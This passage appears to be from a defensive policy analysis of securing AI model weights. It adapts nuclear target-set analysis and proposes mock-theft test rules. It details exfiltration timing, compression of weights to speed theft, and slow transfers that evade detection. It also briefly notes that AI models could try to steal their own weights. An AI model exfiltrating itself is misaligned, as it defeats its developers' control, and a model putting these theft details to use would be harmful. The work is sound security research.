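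The last row of the table shows what happens when the list of target sets is incomplete. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and model weights, said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, and expected the practice to decline. A readable copy on a laptop is another target set with one element, and strong protection elsewhere does not protect it. RAND makes the same point about extra, less secure copies. Its second security level allows untracked copies on a developer's internal network if they all meet the rules, but from the third level the developer must keep the weights in a small number of centrally managed places. A developer has to know where all the copies are before it can claim to have found all the target sets.

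The analysis should also include people. The NRC counts operator actions as target set elements, and the nearest equivalent for model weights is permission to make a copy. RAND would limit the ability to copy weights to 20 people at the third level and would require several people to approve each full copy. If two officials can together approve a copy, {official 1, official 2} is a target set, whether they cooperate with the thief or the thief misuses their accounts.

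### Elements that a thief can collect over time

A thief does not have to obtain every element of a target set in one attack. Someone who steals an encrypted copy of the weights this year can keep it and wait for a chance to get the key. Reactor operators can repair a pump or restore power before the next attack, but a developer cannot erase the thief's copy.

The developer can still make the stolen copy useless by encrypting its own copies with a new key and then erasing every trace of the old one. This works only if the thief does not already have the old key and no forgotten backup of it survives. At its fifth security level, RAND would have developers keep no alternative way to recover a key, so that losing it means losing the data forever. A developer following that policy could lose its own data by accident, but it could destroy an old key much more reliably.

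If the developer re-encrypted its own copies with a new key but did not destroy the old one, the old key would still decrypt the thief's copy.

### Why an extra copy is not like a spare pump

Suppose that a reactor has three pumps, any one of which can cool the core, and that attackers have a 5 percent chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, the core loses its cooling with probability:

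0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125 percent

Now suppose that a developer has three readable copies of its weights, and that a thief has a 5 percent chance of obtaining each. The thief needs only one, so the chance of theft is:

1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95) = 14.3 percent

The chance of losing any one item is the same in both cases, but the developer is more than a thousand times as likely to suffer the loss it is trying to prevent. Adding items widens the gap:

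| Number of items | Chance of losing all | Chance of losing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| 2 | 0.25 percent | 9.75 percent |
| 3 | 0.0125 percent | 14.3 percent |
| 10 | About 1 in 10 trillion | 40 percent |

Extra copies do protect a developer against sabotage, because attackers who want to delete the model have to find and destroy every copy. The middle column applies in this case. With the same three copies, a developer can therefore be very safe from losing its model but quite likely to have it stolen. Thiergart and colleagues want their standard to protect both the secrecy and the availability of the weights, so a developer following it could not just keep as few copies as possible.

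Encryption removes most of the conflict. With three encrypted copies and one key, the thief's chance of getting both a copy and the key is 14.3 percent × 5 percent, or about 0.7 percent. With ten copies it is 2 percent, and it cannot exceed 5 percent however many copies there are, because the thief still needs the key. A developer worried about sabotage can keep more encrypted backups without adding much risk of theft, if it is confident that the key is safe.

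In this calculation, giving each copy its own key slightly raises the thief's chance, from 0.71 to 0.75 percent, because there are now three keys to steal and any copy with its matching key is enough. Separate keys are useful for other reasons, such as limiting who can read which checkpoint.

### Splitting the key

A developer can make the key harder to steal by splitting it into shares, so that a thief has to obtain several of them. The shares then work like a reactor's target set, in which losing one item is not enough for an attack to succeed.

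A simple version uses a straight line. Suppose the key is the number 7, and the developer picks the line *y* = 7 + 3*x* and gives three employees the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16), one each. Any two of them can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One employee alone can draw a line through their point to any number on the axis, and so learns nothing about the key. Real systems use much larger numbers and a different kind of arithmetic to ensure that a single share reveals nothing about the key.

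If a thief has a 5 percent chance of stealing each share, independently, the chance of getting at least two of the three is:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.73 percent

That is about a seventh of the risk to a single key. The developer also has to worry about losing shares. If fire or sabotage has a 5 percent chance of destroying each one, the number of shares needed to rebuild the key determines which danger is greater:

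| Shares needed | Chance that a thief gets the key | Chance that the developer loses the key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 14.3 percent | 0.0125 percent |
| 2 of 3 | 0.73 percent | 0.73 percent |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0125 percent | 14.3 percent |

Requiring two of three shares makes both theft and destruction less likely than with a single key, which has a 5 percent chance of each. A developer that cares much more about theft than about losing the model might still require all three.

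For the invented developer, splitting the key replaces {copy 1, key} with three sets, each containing copy 1 and a different pair of shares. The same happens for copy 2. The risk from the stored copies falls from about 0.5 percent to 0.07 percent, but the total risk falls only from 5.5 to 5.1 percent, because {memory} is unchanged. If the developer protects the memory first, as in the fourth row of the earlier table, splitting the key cuts the remaining risk from 0.7 to 0.3 percent.

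A split key also has to be rebuilt somewhere before it can be used. If an ordinary server does this from two shares each time the model starts, a thief who can read that server's memory needs no shares. The analyst would have to put {copy 1, server} and {copy 2, server} back on the list. To avoid this, RAND's fourth level would have the accelerator's protected area generate the key and never release it. Thiergart and colleagues likewise call for key storage that the host computer cannot reach.

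Their draft would also require two authorized people for critical operations on the most sensitive models, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. Developers could enforce this by splitting the key or by building an approval process into their software. Splitting the key is stronger in principle, because an administrator may be able to switch off an approval process, but a person with only one share cannot rebuild the key whatever the software allows.

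### When one weakness reaches several elements

All these figures assume that losing one element doesn't make it easier to lose the next. In practice, three employees with one share each may use laptops that the same administrator manages, or store their shares in the same program. A dishonest administrator or a flaw in the program could expose all three shares.

To see how much this matters, suppose each share still has a 5 percent chance of theft, but part of that risk comes from a shared weakness that exposes every share at once:

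| Part of the 5 percent risk that is shared | All three stolen | At least two stolen | At least one stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0125 percent | 0.73 percent | 14.3 percent |
| One fifth | 1.0 percent | 1.5 percent | 12.5 percent |
| Half | 2.5 percent | 2.7 percent | 9.8 percent |
| All | 5 percent | 5 percent | 5 percent |

Even a small shared weakness removes much of the benefit of splitting a key. If the weakness accounts for a fifth of the risk, the chance of losing two shares doubles, and the chance of losing all three rises 80-fold. If all the risk is shared, three shares give no more protection than one key.

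The last column shows the opposite effect. When a single theft is enough, as with readable copies, shared weaknesses slightly reduce the total risk, because the thefts tend to happen together instead of on separate occasions. This suggests that a developer should keep its key shares on systems that have as little in common as possible. Storing readable copies on three different systems doesn't bring the same benefit, because it gives a thief three different chances, and the thief may succeed through the weakest system.

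The draft standard of Thiergart and colleagues applies this logic to links between buildings. It would put two encryption devices from different suppliers one after the other, so that a thief must defeat both and a flaw in one supplier's product would not open the other. The draft also includes a warning from the US government's standards agency that variety adds complexity, which can lead to mistakes.

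RAND asks for something similar throughout a developer's defenses. It defines security layers as independent if each should hold even when all the others have failed, and it would require two such layers at the third security level, four at the fourth and eight at the fifth. If each layer independently had a 10 percent chance of failing, all eight would fail together once in 100 million attempts. But if a thief had a 1 percent chance of taking over an administrator account that could switch off all eight, the chance of losing them all would be about a million times higher.

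RAND proposes that reviewers test each layer separately and treat the failure of any one as a failure of the system's security. This is much stricter than the NRC's rule for target sets, under which the defenders can lose every element but one without failing. The stricter rule is sensible for weights because layers that look independent in a diagram may share an account or a piece of software.

An AI model could also be a shared weakness. Thiergart and colleagues count models that try to steal their own weights as a kind of insider threat, though their first draft includes no measures specific to that threat. If a developer let the same model help administer all three systems that hold key shares, the analyst should treat that model like an administrator with access to all three.

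### Which attackers could complete a set?

To screen out sets that the assumed attacker could not complete, as a nuclear licensee can, a developer would need to say which attacker it had in mind. RAND's categories are the obvious starting point:

| Security level | Attackers the system should stop | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Not specified |
| 2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at random | Not specified |
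| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | 2 |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 4 |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

Which target sets matter depends on the attacker a developer plans for. RAND identified 38 methods of attack and judged that eight were probably beyond the first three categories of attacker but feasible for one or both of the others. It introduces special protection for weights in the accelerator's memory only at the fourth security level. A developer aiming for the second level might therefore screen out {memory}, while one worried about foreign intelligence agencies could not.

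The levels rest mostly on expert judgment. RAND interviewed about 30 people from government, the security industry and AI companies, who largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed widely about the top two. Some thought the measures for level 3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels are useful for deciding what to build next, but they are not evidence that a system built to level 4 would stop the attackers listed for that level.

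Thiergart and colleagues describe the level 5 attacker in more detail. Their draft assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, spending years and up to $1 billion on the attack. This is fairly close to a design basis threat. But an NRC licensee must be able to defeat *any* attack up to its design basis threat, whereas RAND asks only that people could plausibly claim a level 5 system would stop *most* operations of this kind. The draft is also voluntary, and members of the SL5 Task Force wrote it. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, lists AI company decision-makers, chip suppliers and data center operators among the participants. These people know what is practical, but they also have an interest in a standard their own companies can meet.

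No developer could have met level 5 when RAND wrote its report, and RAND thought doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. The task force wants companies to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to achieve it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes purpose-built sites for running trained models at this level, with one-way data links and strict separation between parts of the system. Limited connections and fixed software would make such a site less convenient to use but would also leave fewer target sets to find and defend.

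Another RAND report draws on nuclear regulation and other fields for ways to make AI developers follow security standards. It lists security requirements and compliance checks as two of the four foundations of such a system. Target sets could help with both because they turn a general duty to protect the weights into a list of specific combinations that an inspector can review.

The method is much less useful for protecting what a developer's researchers know. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the five levels to discoveries about how to build better models, which may exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories. An employee can reveal some of these discoveries in a short conversation. If any of 50 people could explain a discovery, the developer would have 50 target sets with one element each and would have to protect all of them.

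## When would stopping the intruders count as a pass in a test of an AI developer?

Stopping the intruders should count as a pass only if no usable copy of the weights has left the developer's control. A security team that expels intruders after a usable copy has left fails the test, just as nuclear guards fail if they shoot the last attacker after losing both pumps.

### Denial and containment for data

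A developer can keep intruders from reading the weights, which corresponds to denial at a nuclear fuel facility, or keep a copy from leaving its systems, which corresponds to containment. Containment is enough to pass a test of theft, because intruders who read every weight but send nothing out have no copy once they lose access. Intruders who control the developer's computers might also run the model there without its usual safeguards, much as attackers might use uranium inside the building. But the developer can end that misuse by cutting off their access, and can test for it separately.

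A fuel facility can fall back on recovering stolen material, but recovery hardly works for data. Guards who recover stolen uranium can weigh it to see whether any is missing, but police who seize a drive with stolen weights on it can't tell whether the thief made another copy first.

The testers must decide in advance where the developer's control ends. Suppose an employee carries the weights out of the server room on a drive, and guards catch the employee in the parking lot. The developer passes if the boundary is the site's gate and the guards can show that the drive never connected to anything on the way, but fails if the boundary is the server room door.

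### Can a developer limit the harm afterwards?

This rule may seem too strict, because a developer can still limit the damage after a theft. It might get the stolen copy deleted, help the police arrest the thief, or release a better model so quickly that the stolen one loses its value. A developer that does all this within a day has performed better than one that takes a year to notice the theft.

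Deletion works only if the thief has not made another copy. Suppose a hosting company wipes the server that received the weights, and there is a 90 percent chance that no other copy exists. The developer has still lost control of the model in one in ten such cases, and it cannot know which. An arrest may prevent the next theft and reveal who paid for this one, but it does not restore the developer's control if another copy exists.

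Replacing the model mainly protects the developer's income. Once a better model is available, the stolen one is less useful to a thief who wants to sell a competing service, but it still works as a tool for cyberattacks. It becomes less useful for attacks when possible victims improve their defenses. For example, AP's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that, according to a US official, one of Anthropic's models found these vulnerabilities within hours, though the official added that this did not mean the model could exploit them that quickly. If the government fixes those vulnerabilities, a stolen copy becomes less useful against those systems, so an early warning of a theft is useful.

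A developer can also prepare to trace a stolen model. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) hid a watermark in one layer of a small model's weights. The watermark could record where and when a copy was in use. They could still read it after further ordinary training, but they did not test whether a thief could remove it deliberately. A watermark helps a developer recognize its model and find out how the theft happened, but it does not recover the model.

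Testers should therefore measure how quickly a developer discovers a theft and how well it responds. They should report these results separately from whether the theft succeeded, because the later harm also depends on what the thief does.

### How long does a copy take to leave?

The time needed to send a model over a network is its size divided by the speed of the connection. A hypothetical model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte (8 bits) each, takes up 8 trillion bits. Sending it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, and about 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second.

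The delay from a slow transfer, like the delay from a wall at a nuclear plant, helps the defenders only after detection. Suppose the developer's security team needs four hours to confirm an alarm, find the connection the intruders are using and cut it. At 10 megabits per second, the critical detection point comes about nine days into the transfer, so an alarm on any of the first nine days is early enough. At 1 gigabit per second, even an alarm in the first second is too late, so the team can succeed only by detecting the intruders before they start sending.

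The developer could respond faster by letting software cut the connection automatically. But every false alarm would then interrupt service for customers, which might tempt staff to make the alarm less sensitive.

### Limits on outgoing data

A developer can create this delay by limiting how fast data may leave the systems that hold its weights. Weights are unusually large compared with other data worth stealing, so a limit that hardly affects a text conversation can delay a thief for days.

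Anthropic adopted such limits in May 2025, when it strengthened its security for the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls them "preliminary" and more experimental than the other new measures. The company expected to lower the limits over time until even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very difficult to send out the weights before anyone noticed. Its security systems could then block suspicious traffic. While working on the limits, Anthropic had already had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect and respond to intruders. The company also saw the limits as a step toward keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, if that became necessary.

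Anthropic's document does not give the limits themselves, so an outsider cannot calculate how much delay they provide. A test could measure it.

A limit on outgoing traffic can't be lower than what customers need. Brown and colleagues estimate that a typical user of a text service receives about 240,000 bits a day. A service with 100 million such users would send out 24 trillion bits a day, three times the size of the invented model. A thief who could hide data in 1 percent of this traffic would need 33 days to send the model. If each user also received one image a day, traffic would be about 50 times greater, and the thief could send the model in less than a day using the same 1 percent.

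For this reason, Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the servers that hold a language model's weights apart from those that produce images and sound. The language model's servers then need to send out only text, so the developer can set a much lower upload limit on their connection. Brown and colleagues consider strict upload limits one of the most straightforward and effective defenses.

### Delay without detection

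A long transfer helps the developer only if it has a reasonable chance of noticing. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance *p* of detection each day, and count the theft as a failure if detection comes before the last of the weights has left. If the transfer takes *T* days, the chance that the thief finishes unnoticed is:

(1 − *p*)ᵀ

Suppose the developer has a 10 percent chance of noticing the theft each day. A thief who needs 9.3 days then succeeds 38 percent of the time. If the developer lowers the transfer limit from 10 megabits per second to 1, the thief needs 93 days and almost never succeeds.

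Brown and colleagues use a much lower figure for *p*, 0.1 percent a day, because they expect careful attackers to keep the risk low. At that rate, a theft that takes 9.3 days succeeds 99 percent of the time and one that takes 93 days succeeds 91 percent of the time, so the lower limit achieves very little. Nobody seems to know the true figure for any developer, and a mock theft is one of the few ways to learn about it.

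The formula treats detection as the end of the theft, which makes the developer's security look better than it is. If the security team needs four hours to react, an alarm in the last four hours of the transfer comes too late to stop it. This delay makes little difference to a transfer that lasts nine days, but a three-hour transfer would finish before the team could react, even if the alarm came at the start.

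### What makes the estimate too optimistic

A thief can compress the weights before sending them. RAND's 2024 report advised developers to assume that a thief might need to send only a tenth of the data. Brown and colleagues found that more extreme compression might work, because a thief can repair the damage afterwards with a little more training. The table shows how long it would take to send out the invented model at different levels of compression.

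| Limit on outgoing data | 8 bits per weight (uncompressed) | 1 bit per weight | 0.1 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 17 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 28 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 11.6 days | 28 hours |

The evidence is better for the third column than for the last. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to just over 1, then trained it a little more. Its score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 percent. The score of a model with 7 billion weights fell further, from 70.5 to 61.2 percent at a little over 2 bits per weight and to 48.5 percent at 1.5 bits, though they gave it much less additional training.

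Their most extreme estimate, 0.1 bits per weight, comes from a model with 70 billion weights. They found that its compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals, but they did not fully test how well the compressed model would work. All these models are also far smaller than the ones a developer would most want to protect. They found signs that larger models are easier to compress, so a cautious developer should plan for the third column and test its own models to see whether the last column is realistic.

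A thief may also send data more slowly than the limit allows. If the thief in the earlier example uses only a tenth of the permitted 10 megabits per second, the transfer takes 93 days instead of 9.3. If the daily chance of detection falls in proportion, from 10 percent to 1 percent, the thief's chance of success is 39 percent, almost the same as before. Slowing down helps the thief only if it reduces the daily chance of detection by a larger factor than it lengthens the transfer. If the daily chance of detection falls to 0.1 percent, because the traffic is lost in normal variation, the thief succeeds 91 percent of the time. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their formula does not include the effect of speed on detection.

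Network limits do not stop someone from carrying the weights out. The invented model fits on a one-terabyte drive, which a thief could fill in 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second. Brown and colleagues exclude physical insiders from their analysis. Anthropic's 2025 security standard covers ordinary employees but not "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights. The standard requires a second person to approve access to weights, which makes such a theft harder, but Anthropic does not promise in it to stop one.

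The number of buildings that hold the weights also matters, because a thief needs to get into only one of them. In the blog post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka argues that Anthropic's weights are in many data centers belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose staff might be able to extract them. A reply written on Anthropic's behalf said that the company applied the same protections in cloud environments as elsewhere. Applying the same protections everywhere does not show that they work everywhere, so a test should include at least one site that the developer does not run.

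Finally, a thief can try again. If the security team stops one transfer after 40 percent of the weights have left and a second after another 40 percent, a third attempt needs only the remaining 20 percent. The developer must therefore add up what has left in every incident involving the same weights.

Training a new version partly sets back an attacker who has stolen only some of the weights, because pieces of two versions may not fit together. Brown and colleagues examined whether a developer could get the same effect more cheaply by regularly changing the weights without changing how the model behaves. They found that an attacker could reverse the change in one layer of a small model, though rebuilding the whole model seemed much harder. A developer should not rely on this defense until someone has tested it on a complete model.

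### Draft rules for the outcome of a test

The following rules are a new draft that no regulator or developer has adopted. They adapt the four labels in the NRC's report on 2025.

- Effective: the intruders took nothing that counts toward a usable copy, and the developer removed their access before the test ended.
- Marginal: no usable copy left, but the intruders took an element of a target set or part of one, or still had access when the test ended.
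- Ineffective: the intruders moved everything they needed for a usable copy out of the developer's control, whatever happened to them afterwards.
- Indeterminate: the evidence does not show whether a usable copy left, or a mistake in running the test badly distorted the result.

The table applies these rules to the hypothetical developer that keeps two encrypted copies of its weights and one key. In this example, the developer has tested its model and found that 10 percent of the data is enough for a usable copy.

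| How the test ends | Outcome | What the developer must do next |
|---|---|---|
| The intruders take the key but no copy | Marginal | Encrypt its copies with a new key and destroy the old one |
| The developer stops a transfer of readable weights after 3 percent | Marginal | Add the 3 percent to anything that leaves later |
| The developer stops the same transfer after 30 percent | Ineffective | Fix the weakness and repeat the test |
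| A full encrypted copy leaves without the key | Marginal | Switch to a new key and destroy the old one before the intruders can reach it |
| A full usable copy leaves, and the developer catches the intruders an hour later | Ineffective | Fix the weakness and repeat the test |
| The records are too poor to show how much left | Indeterminate | Improve the records and repeat the test |

The NRC dropped the marginal label in 2026, but the case for it is stronger in tests of AI developers, because intruders who leave with a key or part of a model start their next attempt closer to success. A developer that rated such a result simply as effective might not change its key.

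The stolen encrypted copy is the hardest case, because the developer can still make it useless by destroying the old key. The testers should treat this like an operator action at a reactor and require the developer to show it can destroy every copy of the key while the mock intruders are still looking for one. If the intruders find a key first, or the developer cannot show that the old key is gone, the testers should rate the outcome ineffective.

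The rule for partial transfers depends on the 10 percent figure, which could be wrong. If someone later finds a way to make a model work with 2 percent of the data, the transfer the developer stopped at 3 percent becomes a successful theft. The developer should therefore record every partial loss and reassess those losses when compression improves.

A developer should not be able to avoid failing by keeping poor records. If an indeterminate result had milder consequences than an ineffective one, a developer that expected to lose would gain from keeping few records. Repeating the test removes part of this incentive. The rules could also count a second indeterminate result as ineffective if poor records caused it again. A real break-in can't be rerun, so a developer that can't tell whether its weights were taken should assume they were.

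### What a valid verdict needs

The mock intruders need something safe to steal, so testers can use a file of dummy weights in place of the real model and send it to a computer they control. The intruders can actually copy this file, which makes the test more realistic in one respect than a mock gun battle, where attackers can only pretend to blow up a pump.

The dummy has to be about as large and as compressible as the real weights, since both properties affect how long the theft takes. A file of random numbers barely compresses, so the theft would look slower than a real one, while a file of zeros compresses to almost nothing. Using the weights of a published model of similar size would avoid both problems. The developer must store and protect the dummy exactly as it does the real weights, and its security team should not be able to tell the difference.

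The attackers should have no stake in whether the developer passes. Anthropic says that it runs its own red-team exercises (simulated attacks) and regularly hires outside experts to attack its systems. Both are good ways to find weaknesses, but in that account Anthropic does not specify what the attackers must achieve for the defense to fail. A company that chooses and pays its testers can choose ones who will not embarrass it, as can a nuclear licensee that runs its own exercise. An AI developer also has no inspectors to watch the test unless it invites them.

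The testers must state which attacker they are simulating. Anthropic's 2025 standard is meant to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, ordinary employees and states that attack many targets indiscriminately, but not states that specifically target Anthropic. If mock attackers with the skills of a leading intelligence agency stole the dummy, the theft would reveal a real danger but would not show that Anthropic had missed its own standard. The testers should also state which AI models the attackers may use, since these can now find weaknesses much faster than people can.

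The test plan should also specify where the attack begins. Brown and colleagues assume that the attacker has already broken into the server and can read the weights. A test that starts there measures only containment, not how hard it is to break in. Starting there may still make sense for one part of a test, because attackers who fail at the first barrier never reach the limits on outgoing data.

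Everyone has to agree in advance when the test stops. It should not stop as soon as someone notices the intruders, because noticing them does not cut the connection. If the limit is 1 megabit per second, a thief would need 93 days to send the whole uncompressed model, so a two-week test is too short to show whether the developer would stop the theft. The testers could let the transfer run for months, or start with most of the dummy model already outside and see whether the developer notices the rest leaving. The second option is quicker but leaves out the early weeks, when the developer might have noticed the thief.

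Lastly, the testers need enough evidence to show that nothing was taken. They can count what reaches their own computer, so they should usually know whether they succeeded. The developer needs separate records, because real thieves will not report what they took. If the testers received nothing, but the developer's records could not have shown this, the outcome can still be rated effective, but the developer has a serious problem to fix.

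Counting outgoing data helps, but a slow theft may not stand out in the totals. At 10 megabits per second, a thief sends 108 gigabytes a day. The text service in the earlier example normally sends about 3,000 gigabytes a day. If that amount varies by about 150 gigabytes from day to day, the theft would not stand out in any one day's total. Over nine days the thief sends 972 gigabytes, while the nine-day total would normally vary by about 450 gigabytes if the days are independent. An excess just over twice the usual variation is suspicious, but a busy week could also cause it. The developer therefore also needs records of who read the weights and where each connection led, stored where intruders cannot change them.

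Even if a test meets all these conditions, a single pass remains weak evidence, as it does at a nuclear plant.

### What outsiders test in late 2026

Most of the outside testing that developers have publicly agreed to concerns what their models can do, not whether someone could steal them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, examines models for national security risks before release. It announced three agreements in May 2026 and had already completed more than 40 evaluations, according to *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026). The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

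Developers also give versions of their models with weaker safeguards to CAISI. This makes the tests more informative, but if such a version runs outside the developer's systems, it is another copy to protect, and it would be especially useful to a thief.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the government to set up a voluntary process for vetting the most advanced models for up to a month before release, as AP reports. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own, has a leading part in the government's new testing program. The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A test of what a model can do doesn't show how well its developer protects it, but the NSA would be a good source of mock attackers for a test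 of defenses against foreign intelligence agencies, since it knows how such agencies work.

The government may also be doing more than the public knows, since *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that some of the safety measures under discussion are secret. Somebody may already have run a mock theft at an AI company without announcing it.

The most prominent public commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promises to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the work.

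The auditor is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is not a criterion for failure, because it depends on what the company intended. An alarm designed to report unusual traffic within a day operates as intended if it goes off after 20 hours, even if thieves took the weights within two. The accord's controls also mainly concern how the models behave, such as whether they hack into other systems, and do not expressly include protecting the weights from theft.

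The accord does not set up a common auditor or a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies have promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. They could use these meetings to define what counts as a failed defense of the weights, which would be easier to agree on before any of them has failed a test.

Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. In July 2026 the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the state's new law as the only US AI law that requires a third-party audit. A draft federal bill would have the government license organizations to do these audits, and Virginia has told its officials to study a similar system.

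The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models. From January 2028 they must publish a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer by insiders or outsiders. Every year they must hire an independent auditor to check whether they comply with the law, including the duty to follow their own framework. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules on financial independence would also be good rules for mock attackers.

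The audit provisions do not require a mock attack or define a failed defense. One part of the Act's definition of a "critical safety incident", which a developer must normally report within 72 hours, covers stolen weights, but only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. That condition makes sense for recording harm, but it comes far too late for judging security, because a thief could copy a developer's best model before anyone is hurt.

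A developer could fill this gap by adding a yearly mock theft to its published framework, with a stated attacker and a definition of failure. The Act requires developers to follow their published frameworks, so the auditor would have to check whether the developer had carried out the test as promised. The Act also lets developers remove security details from what they publish, so the developer could report the outcome without revealing how the attackers got in.
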